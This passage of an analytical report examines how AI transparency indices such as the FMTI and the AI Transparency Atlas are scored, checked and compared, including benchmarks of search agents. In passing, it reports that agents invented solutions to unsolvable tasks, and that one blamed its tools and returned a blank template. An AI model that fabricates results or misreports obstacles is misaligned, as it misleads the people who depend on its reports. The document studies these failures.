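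Every question in this test had an answer somewhere in the collection, but in a transparency search, the company has published nothing for many indicators. An agent that does well on this test may still do badly when it should report that there is nothing to find.

### Longer searches on the open web

*MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 162 questions that require evidence from images, video or other non-text sources on the web. The best agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 40.1 percent correctly. Five undergraduates who searched without AI answered 71.4 percent of a random sample of 50 questions correctly. The agent's figure appears to be for all 162 questions, so the comparison is approximate.

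Extra time helped the students more than the agent. If answers that took over five minutes are counted as wrong, the students scored 59.2 percent and the agent 34.0 percent. Time beyond five minutes added 12 points for the students and six for the agent. The students eventually solved 30 percent of the questions they had not answered correctly within five minutes, and the agent solved 9 percent. The students' gain was only about six questions, but other agents also used time poorly. Gemini Deep Research, which is designed for long searches, failed to finish on a third of the questions, some of which it worked on for 15 minutes.

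The agent came across 61 percent of the sources that the question writers had listed, more than the students' 49 percent. But only 1.8 percent of the web addresses it saw were on that list, compared with 38 percent for the students. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the agent's count seems to include every search result, while the students recorded only the sources they consulted. The agent got about 64 results per question but opened only three or four pages.

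Gemini answered only 47.7 percent of the questions correctly even when the researchers gave it the right sources, so finding sources was also not the agent's main problem. AI companies publish most of their disclosures as text, so an agent should do better on them than on questions chosen to require pictures and video. The finding about time is more likely to apply to these disclosures, since agents also repeated unproductive searches in the collection of PDFs.

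### How agents' errors would distort a transparency score

In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed in more detail how agents' searches fail. They tested six models in four commercial agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies, but did not compare them with humans. Eleven of the tasks asked for reports on recent developments in technology, and the failures on these fell into five types. The last column shows the inferred effect of each type on an index like the FMTI.

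| Error | Share of failures | Example | Likely effect on a transparency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise retrieval | About 35% | No model found all three research papers that one task required, though some found related ones | False negative, or a false positive if a scorer accepts the related document |
| Outdated memory | About 30% | Claude Opus 4.6 valued the legal AI company Harvey at about $3 billion instead of $8 billion | Either, depending on what the company has changed |
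| Rigid search | About 15% | GPT-5.2 sometimes blamed its tools and returned a blank template | False negative |
| Mixed-up details | About 10% | Claude Opus 4.6 credited a paper to the wrong university | False positive |
| Positive-information bias | About 10% | No model reported the forced sale of Robin AI, a failed startup | False negative for admissions, false positive for withdrawn policies |

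When a search fails, an agent may fill the gap with **outdated information** from its training. Suppose a company described the training data of its previous model but not of its current one. The agent could report the old description and earn the company a point it doesn't deserve. If the company had instead started to publish its energy use, the agent might wrongly report that it doesn't. Both errors would hide changes from one year to the next in an annual index.

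In the Harvey example, the model's answer included no warning that its figures might be old. Requiring a link for every finding, as the FMTI team did, would expose the resulting false positives but not the false negatives.

**Mixed-up details** can lead an agent to credit one model with another's disclosure, such as by attributing a small model's energy use to the company's flagship. If the agent copies the wrong number from the right document, the yes-or-no score is still correct, but the number misleads anyone who relies on it. In tasks that combined tables from several documents, Lu and colleagues found that agents put about 5 percent of numbers in the wrong row or column when there were fewer than 20, and about 25 percent when there were more than 100. Working on one indicator at a time should reduce this risk.

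**Positive-information bias** arises because ordinary searches mostly return good news. The agents searched for AI startups and found funding announcements, but none searched for bankruptcies. The FMTI also gives points to companies that admit they have no bug bounty or energy figures. An agent that searches only for bug bounties and energy figures could miss these admissions, so the most candid companies would lose points. It could also miss a notice that a company has withdrawn a policy. A prompt that explicitly asks for such statements might help, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

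When a purchasing task had no solution because its requirements conflicted, most agents made one up instead of reporting that none existed. If a company had disclosed nothing on an indicator, an agent with the same tendency would present weak evidence for that indicator.

### How often models guess

One measure of this tendency comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of factual knowledge, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the "hallucination rate" as:

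incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 percent.

These figures are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent means about 18 wrong answers, and a rate of 4 percent means about one. A model can also have high accuracy and still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

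The 59 percent rate suggests that an agent using GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher risk of the outdated-memory error when a search fails. That risk matters most for topics on which companies publish little, such as training data. The agent would not necessarily invent evidence for 59 percent of undisclosed indicators, because the test measures recall of facts, whereas a search agent can look for evidence and may be instructed to cite it.

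### Which errors recur and which depend on the model

Imprecise retrieval is the most consistent error. Claude made it in the FMTI experiment, GPT-5.1 made it in Chicago, and the models in AlphaEval made it too, all on quite different tasks, so a team should expect it from any agent and budget for experts to check the findings. Agents also searched repeatedly and unproductively in both the PDF collection and MERRIN. Every model in AlphaEval showed the bias towards positive information, but the evidence comes from a few tasks in one study.

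Reliance on outdated memory depends much more on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 made the Harvey error in two different agent products, which suggests the model is the cause, while Gemini 3 Pro more often acknowledged uncertainty. Failure to find the right document also varies by model, accounting for 4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and 21 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the PDF test. Stopping a search early depends partly on the software around the model. On one AlphaEval task, GPT-5.2 scored 0 out of 1 in Claude Code but 0.4 in Codex, which encourages more searching.

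People made different errors from the agents. In MERRIN, most of the students' wrong answers were small slips, such as a count that was off by one. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), an earlier comparison on long web searches, found that people's most common error was overlooking a stated requirement. For example, one participant listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution.

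The FMTI's researchers, by contrast, mostly missed documents altogether, probably because participants in these tests knew an answer existed and kept looking, while someone searching for a company's disclosures has to decide when to stop. These tests therefore probably underestimate how much people would miss in a transparency search and how much an agent could add.

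## Scoring by language models alone

In the FMTI experiment, experts checked what the search agent found and people set every score. Three researchers at the College of Wooster and New York University released the *AI Transparency Atlas* in December 2025. Its software searches for the documents and language models score them, with no human checking the findings or setting the scores.

The team automated the work because companies' documentation is so inconsistent. It counted 947 different section names in 100 model cards from Hugging Face, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A program that looks for fixed headings would miss much of this content, but a language model can recognise it under different names.

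### How the pipeline works

The Atlas scores each model on eight sections, based partly on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements and partly on the FMTI. The text of the paper gives the number of subsections as 23, but its table lists 36, and so does the project's website. The pipeline takes one subsection at a time:

1. It generates search queries, for example about a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules).
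2. It sends them to Perplexity's search service, which returns passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, with their sources.
3. Three language models read the passages independently. Each labels the documentation "detailed" (specific and usable), "mentioned" (present but vague) or "absent".
4. The label that at least two of them chose becomes the result.
5. The pipeline converts the labels into points and adds them up.

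Safety evaluation is worth 25 of the 100 points, and critical risk, which includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, is worth 20. A description of the training dataset is worth 7 points, and figures on energy use are worth 1.

The paper and the *AI Transparency Atlas* website describe the last step differently. The paper scores vague statements lower than detailed ones, though it gives no value for "mentioned". According to the website, a subsection earns full points if the information is present and none if it is absent.

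The paper's results fit the website's rule better. Across all the models, companies lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and 116 on child safety. Each of these subsections is worth four points per model, and all three totals are multiples of four. This would always be true if each model earned either full points or none, with 37, 31 and 29 models earning none. If vague statements earned half points, all three totals would be multiples of four only by chance.

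The team argues that companies can't easily raise their scores with superficial statements, but they can if the rule counts a vague mention as present.

### Cost and findings

The Atlas team scored 50 models for less than $3, including the searches. Three judges assessed each model on 36 subsections, making 5,400 judgments in total. By comparison, the 2025 FMTI took Wan and colleagues a year and covered 13 companies. The Atlas is cheap enough to rerun whenever a company releases a model, and it could include small developers that no human team would have time to score.

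xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta score about 80 percent, while most providers score below 60. *AI Transparency Atlas* concludes that the largest gaps are in safety documentation, but this partly reflects how it weights each item. Results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are worth only one point. If all 50 models lacked them, they would lose 50 points in total, less than half the points lost for child safety. The number of models that lack each item would be a better guide because it doesn't depend on the weights.

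The results also suggest that the Atlas is lenient about training data. If no subsection lost more points than deception, which lost 148, at most 21 of the 50 models lacked a description of their training dataset. Wan and colleagues, by contrast, found that training data is among the topics companies disclose least about. The two projects cover different models, but the FMTI also requires much more detail, such as the main data sources and the mix of languages.

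The paper does not compare any of its scores with human scores. The team writes that it "validated" the pipeline on vision, multimodal, open and closed models. This shows that the software runs on many kinds of model, but does not show that its labels are right. The paper also does not name the three judges, report how often they agreed, or explain what happens when all three choose different labels.

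### What a majority vote can correct

Voting removes errors that the judges make independently. Suppose each of three judges gives the wrong answer to 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

On 36 subsections, a single judge would make between three and four errors, and the majority would make about one.

With three labels, two mistaken judges may also choose different wrong labels, leaving no majority. If both wrong labels are equally likely, this would happen in 1.35 percent of subsections, or about 24 of the 1,800 in the Atlas.

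The calculation fails if the judges make the same errors. In the table, each judge is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but on some items all three are wrong for the same reason.

| Items on which all three judges err together | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 8% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

The Atlas's three judges are likely to make the same errors because they all read the same search results. If the search misses a system card, they will all mark its contents as absent, and if it returns a document about a different model, they may all accept it. The test on 800 PDF documents showed that language models also tend to fail on the same questions even when they search separately.

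Majority voting increases the error rate on questions that most judges get wrong. If each judge errs 60 percent of the time, the majority errs about 65 percent of the time. This could happen when the answer depends on a detail elsewhere in the document. For example, the first page of xAI's draft risk framework limits its scope to future models, and judges who read only a later passage would not know that.

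### The disagreement over xAI

xAI is among the leaders in the Atlas at about 80 percent, but in the FMTI it ties for last place with 14 points out of 100. An older ranking is closer to the FMTI. ARI, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave xAI's Grok-2 a score of 19.4 out of 100 on 21 metrics, the lowest of seven models.

One possible explanation is that the projects scored different models. The FMTI scored Grok 3, while the Atlas team reviewed the model card for the newer Grok 4.1 when designing its framework. However, the *AI Transparency Atlas* website also has section scores for Grok 3. The totals below combine those scores using the Atlas's weights.

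| Section | Weight | Subsections | Grok 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 15 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Model data | 15 | 3 | 60% | 100% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | 3 | 40% | 40% |
| Intended use | 10 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
| Critical risk | 20 | 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Safety evaluation | 25 | 9 | 64% | 100% |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
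| **Total** | **100** | **36** | **75.5** | **93.5** |

The same model therefore scores 75.5 in one project and 14 in the other, so the choice of model explains only about five of the 66 points between the two projects. The website lists 48 models instead of 50, so it may have changed since the paper appeared, but probably not enough to alter this conclusion.

The weights don't explain the gap either. Grok 3 would still score 75.5 if all eight sections counted equally. According to Wan and colleagues, xAI earned no points for data acquisition, data properties or risks. The matching sections of the Atlas make up 60 percent of its total, so xAI could score at most 40 if the Atlas's weights were applied to the FMTI's judgments.

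Leniency explains more of the gap. If the website describes the scoring correctly, neither project gives partial credit, but the FMTI requires a disclosure to meet every condition in an indicator's notes. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records some related material for at least 27 of the indicators on which Grok 3 scored 0. For instance, xAI had named its computing cluster but had not disclosed how many of the cluster's chips trained the model. If any related material were enough to earn a point, xAI would score between 41 and 46, which would close roughly half of the gap.

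The questions differ too. The Atlas gives 10.5 points for a model's overview, developer, version, release date, inputs and outputs, details that almost any product announcement includes. The FMTI has 12 indicators on usage data and impact that have no real equivalent in the Atlas, and xAI earned no points on them.

If the Atlas were only easier to score well on, other companies' scores should rise by similar amounts. But the scores of three models included in both projects suggest that the Grok 3 result has another problem.

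| Model | Atlas total | FMTI total | Difference | Atlas, critical risk | FMTI, risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 77.5 | 31 | 46.5 | 80% | 20% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 75.5 | 14 | 61.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 68.0 | 41 | 27.0 | 45% | 20% |

All three score higher in the Atlas than in the FMTI, but Grok 3 gains the most and Gemini the least. Google and Meta wrote their own reports for the FMTI, which probably raised their scores there. That can't explain why Grok 3 has a perfect score for critical risk in the Atlas and Gemini has less than half the points.

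### Errors in the scores for Grok 3

Readers can infer some of the Atlas's individual decisions from the section percentages. Grok 3 lost only 1.5 points on model details, so it must have received the four points for describing its architecture. It earned nine of the 15 points for model data, whose subsections are worth seven, six and two, so it must have received the seven points for the training dataset.

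Stanford CRFM records no information on either subject. The FMTI's researchers and its search agent had both looked for it, and xAI had the chance to correct the result before publication.

Grok 3's perfect score for critical risk is even harder to believe. A perfect score requires documentation on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety evaluations and privacy. The FMTI team found a draft framework that covered the first two, for future models only, and no results from any risk test. The score puts Grok 3 above GPT-5 (80 percent) and Gemini 3 Pro (70 percent), although *AI Transparency Atlas* itself describes GPT-5's safety evaluation sections as the most extensive among the five frontier models it reviewed.

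The search may have caused these errors by returning documents about Grok 4 or articles by outsiders. The FMTI counts only what a company itself has disclosed, and the Atlas paper describes no such restriction. Or the judges may have accepted weak evidence. The published scores don't show which happened, but anyone with the passages the pipeline retrieved for Grok 3 could find out by reading them.

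Grok 4's score of 93.5 may be more accurate than Grok 3's. The FMTI has not scored Grok 4, and xAI's documentation seems to have improved. The Atlas team found that the Grok 4.1 card covers refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. A high average for xAI could therefore be partly justified, even though Grok 3's score is not.

The FMTI's report on xAI has two flaws of its own. First, it scores a list of possible safeguards in the draft framework inconsistently. The list earned no point as a description of the model's mitigations, because the framework covers only future models, but it earned a point for mitigations in xAI's products. Second, several entries cite the address of a Grok 5 announcement, probably by mistake in copying, although the report assesses Grok 3. None of those entries earned a point, so correcting both flaws would change the total by about one point.

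### How automated scoring could be tested

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) measures a language model's errors in a related task, writing model cards instead of scoring them. The model first rearranged 48 existing cards into a standard format. It lost a median of 4.5 percent of the items of information and misplaced content in 1.9 percent of the sections.

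The language model did less well when it wrote cards for the same 48 models from research papers, configuration files and other material. Of these cards, 54 percent were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. Most errors were speculation or citations that didn't support the text. Toma and colleagues had chosen popular models with long cards, so results could be worse for poorly documented ones.

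These error rates don't carry over to scoring, but the pattern is relevant. The model was good at sorting information it was given and less reliable at drawing conclusions from several sources. A judge in the Atlas does some of both, because it has to recognise relevant passages and decide whether they are about the right model and specific enough to count.

The FMTI's published reports could be used to test language models as scorers. They contain 1,300 decisions by human scorers, each with the evidence and a reason. A team could give language models the same evidence and scoring notes and compare their scores with the human ones, which would measure errors in judging separately from errors in searching. A second test, in which the models had to find the evidence themselves, would include both kinds of error.

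The team would need to report chance-corrected agreement as well as raw agreement, because a judge that labelled every indicator absent would still match the human scores for xAI on 86 of 100. The team would also need to report how often the judges wrongly awarded points and how often they wrongly withheld them.

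## How scores are checked before publication

The human decisions in the 2025 FMTI can serve as a standard for testing language models only if they are reliable. The FMTI team checks its scores in several ways before publishing them. Each check catches different errors, but a few errors can get past all of them.

### From first mark to published score

Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* opens with a simple case. The indicator asks which methods a company uses to acquire training data. AI21 Labs answered that it uses publicly available data, licensed data, data generated by models, and data from its own products with users' permission. It earned the point. Wan and colleagues describe the process behind every such score in 2025:

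1. In July and August, two team members read the evidence and independently gave the indicator a 1 or a 0.
2. If they differed, they discussed the case and settled on a score based on the indicator's notes.
3. The team sent the company a draft with its disclosures, the provisional scores and the reasons for them. Companies that had not written a report received a draft too.
4. The company had one week to send a first reply. Many then exchanged emails with the team or met by video.
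5. The team set the final score and wrote the final reason. It also changed a few scores to apply the same standard to every company.
6. The company received the finished report for a last check, and the team published it in December.

The published reason for AI21's point is that the company "clearly states the data acquisition methods they use". But the indicator's notes list public datasets and web crawling as separate methods. The phrase "publicly available data" in AI21's answer could mean either or both, and a stricter scorer might have asked which. Readers can judge the decision because the report prints the answer, the notes and the reason together.

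At least some entries were less detailed a year earlier. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) gives the company a point for data size, but the justification field contains only "Not disclosed", apparently a placeholder for a blank.

Readers can also use the published scores to check analyses based on them. Wan and colleagues report that six established technology firms averaged 46.4 points and seven startups averaged 35.6. Recalculated from the companies they list in each group, the averages are 41.0 and 40.4, which are nearly equal. The 46.4 average excludes xAI, although they list it as an established firm.

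The reports give only the final score for each indicator, without the two scorers' separate marks or the provisional score. Readers can check whether a score fits the evidence, but they can't see how the team arrived at it.

### How often the two scorers agreed

The scorers disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions in 2025, so they agreed on 89.4 percent. Bommasani and colleagues report agreement rates of 85.3 percent for 2024 and 85.2 percent for 2023. The 2024 and 2025 papers don't report kappa, but their figures are enough to estimate it.

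| Edition | Decisions | Disagreements | Agreement rate | Average score used | Expected by chance | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 37 | 53% | 0.68 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 58 | 51% | 0.70 |
| 2025, final scores | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 41 | 52% | 0.78 |
| 2025, provisional scores | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 31 | 57% | 0.75 |

The kappa values in the table are estimates from published totals, not the FMTI team's figures. The 2023 estimate is very close to the team's published value of 0.67.

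The kappa estimates assume that both scorers awarded points equally often, at a rate equal to the average score. A difference between the scorers would matter little. Even if the same scorer had given the 1 in all 138 disagreements, kappa for 2025 would still be about 0.78. The assumed rate matters more, because the scorers scored the companies before they replied, when scores were lower. If all 13 scores later rose by the reported average increase, the provisional average was about 31 and kappa was 0.75.

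The estimates also assume the same level of chance agreement for every company. But a scorer who knows that IBM answered almost everything and Midjourney almost nothing can often guess the right score without reading closely. If chance agreement is calculated separately for each company from its final score, it averages 62 percent and kappa is about 0.72, which researchers would still call substantial agreement.

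Part of the improvement since 2024 may be due to easier decisions. Scorers have little to disagree about when a company openly declines to answer, as Amazon and Google did on a combined 63 indicators. Without those indicators, the 2025 rate falls only to 88.8 percent, so clearer indicators and the new example answers probably helped too.

How the team settles disagreements can affect scores a lot. There were 10.6 disagreements per company in 2025, so the average score would have been 10.6 points higher if the team had settled them all in the companies' favour than if it had settled them all against. In the first two editions, the team usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point. The 2025 paper doesn't report how many disagreements ended with the company receiving the point.

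Bommasani and colleagues suggested that later editions might use scorers from outside the research team. This would test whether people who had no part in writing the indicators interpret them the same way. In 2025, both scorers were still team members.

### What a second scorer cannot catch

Both scorers read the same report, so neither can give credit for a document that is missing from it. For example, if Anthropic's report had not included the help-centre article that names its web crawler, both scorers would have given a 0 on that indicator. The agreement rate would have included these scores as a match even though both were wrong.

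Missing information can raise the agreement rate, because two scorers are more likely to agree about an empty entry than about a vague paragraph.

The search agent filled some of these gaps for the six companies that wrote no report. Team members reviewed its findings before the two scorers saw them, so a false positive could earn a point only if the reviewer and both scorers missed the error. But if a reviewer rejected a genuine finding, the scorers never saw it, and only the company was likely to notice.

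The agent may also have made the scorers less independent of each other, because the team kept the agent's explanations of its scores, though not the scores. A scorer who read that a company had failed to meet some criteria could easily infer that the agent had given a 0. If both scorers saw such text, it could have pushed them towards the same answer on any of the 600 decisions about these companies.

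Comparing the agreement rate on these six reports with the rate on the seven company-written ones would give some idea of the effect, but Wan and colleagues publish only the overall rate.

### What happens when companies reply

During the response stage, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each (median 21). Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points (median 9). AI21 Labs' score rose the most, by 19 points, from 47 to 66. Its provisional score was one point above Anthropic's final score.

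The average change of 9.71 points probably covers only the seven companies that wrote their own reports. Scores change by whole points, and among groups of up to 13 companies, only a group of seven can have that average (68 / 7 = 9.71). If the figure does cover only those seven, the provisional average score for all 13 companies was around 35 instead of 31, and kappa was about 0.77.

Wan and colleagues name only two of the six companies that wrote no report, Anthropic and DeepSeek, as having engaged with the team at this stage. The other four, Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, therefore seem to have checked their scores little or not at all.

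A score can rise during this stage for three different reasons:

| Reason | Example | What a full record would show |
|---|---|---|
| The team corrects an error | Both scorers overlooked a sentence in the report | The evidence existed before the provisional score |
| The company adds a disclosure | The company states its energy use for the first time | The evidence appeared after the provisional score |
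| The company is persistent | The team gives in after several emails | There is no new evidence, and a new scorer would still give a 0 |

In the 2023 edition, companies could cite only information that was already public, and they gained one point for every seven scores they contested. In 2025, when they could also add information, they gained about one point for every two indicators they updated. This suggests that new disclosures and clarifications produced most of the 2025 increase. The comparison is rough because the indicators had changed and updating an indicator is different from contesting a score.

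Clarifications are hard to classify as either new disclosures or corrections. If AI21 Labs had explained during this stage that "publicly available data" included pages from its own web crawling, the public would have learned something new, but the team might reasonably have regarded the explanation as correcting a misunderstanding.

A company with enough staff to answer every query can also gain points because it has more chances to supply missing details. This puts busier or smaller companies at a disadvantage, but the points are still correct if the details become public. They would be wrong only if the scoring team gave in to a persistent company without new evidence, and the published results don't show whether that ever happened.

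A response stage can make a company's total less accurate even if it only corrects errors. Suppose the scorers wrongly withhold three points from a company and wrongly award it three others, so its provisional total is correct. The company objects to the three missing points and receives them, but has no reason to mention the three it didn't deserve, so its final total is three points too high. The team's own check for consistency between companies could catch some undeserved points, but it changed only a small number of scores.

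The 2024 reports come closest to distinguishing the reasons for a change in score. Stanford CRFM labels AI21's figure for data size "Disclosed as part of FMTI v1.1", the team's name for the 2024 edition. The label shows that the disclosure is new, but not whether AI21 included it in its first submission or added it after seeing a provisional score.

To tell the three reasons apart, the team could publish each indicator's provisional score, the date its evidence became public and the reason for any change. Someone who took no part in the correspondence could then rescore a sample without seeing the earlier scores. The sample should include undisputed points, since those are the most likely to be uncorrected false positives.

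### The team's ties to companies and regulators

Kevin Klyman, one of the main contributors to the 2025 index, joined Google in October 2025, two months before the results came out. Wan and colleagues write that Klyman started the job after the scores were final and did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

Two of these safeguards apply only from the start date. People usually discuss a job before they begin it, and the team was corresponding with companies about their scores in August and September. The team doesn't state in the paper whether Klyman scored Google's report or took part in that correspondence. Bommasani is also a leader of the index, not an outside reviewer. Nothing in the published results suggests that the team favoured Google, which earned 41 points, but this would be easier to check if the team published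 more detail on who scored which company.

Bommasani was also one of the 13 experts who wrote the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A footnote in the 2025 paper mentions this role but no safeguard. The paper's conflict-of-interest statement omits the role because it covers only ties to companies.

The authorship matters because the paper compares companies that signed the Code with companies that did not. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average, but the gap is only about four points without IBM. Wan and colleagues believe the Code came too late to affect how much companies disclosed in 2025, though they credit it with influencing the content of some disclosures, such as Google's discussion of harmful manipulation.

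The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. The paper states that these partnerships did not affect the methods, data collection, scoring or results, but it describes no procedure for keeping them separate from the work on the index. In 2024, the model that BigCode developed with Hugging Face and ServiceNow came first with 85 points. Shayne Longpre, a member of the index team, had worked on projects affiliated with BigCode in 2023, which Bommasani and colleagues also disclose.

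The team could address most of these concerns by barring people from scoring companies they have recent ties to. It could also ask its advisory board to review those scores. According to Stanford CRFM, the board already advises on how to compute and present the results, and four of its five members work outside Stanford.

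## Measuring change from year to year and version to version

The average FMTI score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but a change in which companies were scored accounts for almost two-thirds of the fall. Most of the indicators also changed, and the FMTI team itself wrote some of the 2025 reports. Stanford HAI announced that transparency had declined, though, and Wan and colleagues write that the fall reversed the previous year's progress.

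### The fall in FMTI scores

The FMTI scored 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, but only nine in both years. The text of the 2025 paper gives enough figures to work out the 2024 scores of eight of these nine. The paper's list of falling scores omits the ninth, AI21 Labs, but Bommasani and colleagues report that it gained 50 points between the first two editions. It scored 25 in 2023, so its 2024 score was 75.

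| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Mean of the nine** | – | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

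These nine companies' scores fell by about 6 points on average, while the mean for the whole index fell by 17. The other 11 points come from companies joining and leaving. The five companies that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6 points, which raised that year's mean by 2.6. The four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the new mean by 8.5.

Part of the remaining fall is explained by a change in who wrote the reports. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the FMTI team wrote Anthropic's and Mistral's. The other seven companies averaged 56.0 points in 2024 and 54.1 in 2025, a fall of less than 2 points. The fall was this small largely because IBM's score rose. Without IBM, the average falls by about 7 points, and five of the seven companies scored lower than in 2024.

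The averages also hide how much the companies' scores diverged. The gap between the highest and lowest of the nine grew from 34 points in 2024 to 77 in 2025. IBM and Meta were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later.

Even the 6-point fall may not mean that companies disclosed less, because the team replaced or reworked 91 of the 100 indicators. Some became stricter and others easier to satisfy, so a company that published the same information in both years could have gained or lost points. Wan and colleagues do not estimate the combined effect of these changes on scores.

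Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods behind a price index, and one solution is to price both the old and new baskets for a period. The FMTI team could score a sample of the 2025 reports against the 2024 indicators as well. The difference between those reports' scores under the two sets of indicators would show how much of the fall came from the new indicators.

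The rise from 2023 to 2024 also needs careful interpretation, because companies started writing their own reports, although the indicators stayed the same. Three companies scored higher in 2024 even though they were assessed on the same model as in 2023. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1.

The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 35.8 points in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. Their 2025 average is still about 7 points above their 2023 average, although Wan and colleagues write that scores have returned to their 2023 level. Five of the six wrote their own reports in 2025 and none did in 2023, so the gain doesn't show that they have become more open on their own initiative.

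### Disclosures that companies stopped making

Nine indicators are identical in all three editions. Comparing nine companies on these indicators gives 81 pairs of answers, which would be the fairest test of whether disclosure declined. Wan and colleagues examined how these answers changed, but they published examples and not a count of the points gained and lost. The examples below, some of which concern other indicators, show that companies stopped disclosing some information.

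| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Data size | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Computation and energy for training | 6 × 10²³ operations and 570 to 760 megawatt-hours | A general statement about its cloud providers' environmental programmes |
| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Enforcement of its usage policy | How it detects misuse, and when it warns, suspends or bans users | A remark that the model can refuse some requests for images |
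| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | Behaviour the model should avoid | Three categories, such as criminal activities | Nothing similar |

In these cases, the companies may not have deleted anything. AI21's figure of 1.2 trillion tokens describes Jurassic-2, the model scored in 2024, and may still be online. But AI21 gave no such figure for Jamba 1.6, the model scored in 2025, so people who use the newer model know less about it.

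All nine companies were scored on a new model in 2025, so a company's score can fall because its flagship model has changed. Mistral was scored in 2024 on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, whose weights are closed. Mistral's upstream score fell by 15 points to zero.

Some losses of detail don't affect the score. In 2024, AI21 reported that it had used 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025, it reported "about 1,500 processors", with a rough split between the two makers. The second answer is less precise, but AI21's score didn't change.

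The examples are good evidence that some companies became less open about particular subjects, but they can't show whether disclosure fell overall. Wan and colleagues chose them to illustrate losses, and companies such as IBM and Writer disclosed more than before.

### Comparing versions of a safety framework

A yearly index can miss changes that a company makes between editions. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between late February and early July 2026. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of such frameworks to find out how many of the changes companies disclosed in their own accounts of the revisions.

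Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Zhu also collected every changelog, announcement and marked-up copy the companies had published to explain their revisions.

The main analysis covers twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. In eight pairs, the company had described the revision in a list of changes or a prose announcement. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. The analysis of each pair had four steps:

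1. **List the commitments in the earlier version.** A commitment is any statement that the company will, should or may do something. A plain description of current practice, such as "we test our models", counts as a firm promise.
2. **Find each commitment in the later version.** The company may have kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. The later version may also contain new commitments.
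3. **Decide whether the change is material.** A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what happens as a result. Rewording with the same force doesn't count.
4. **Check the company's account.** A change is announced if the account tells a reader that this commitment changed in this direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent.

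This produced 710 records, including those for new commitments. Zhu then calculated two versions of what the paper calls the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

For example, Microsoft made 21 material changes in its February 2026 revision. In the changelog, it announced three of them, partially announced five and did not mention 13. The strict rate is (13 + 5) / 21, or 86 percent, and the lenient rate is 13 / 21, or 62 percent.

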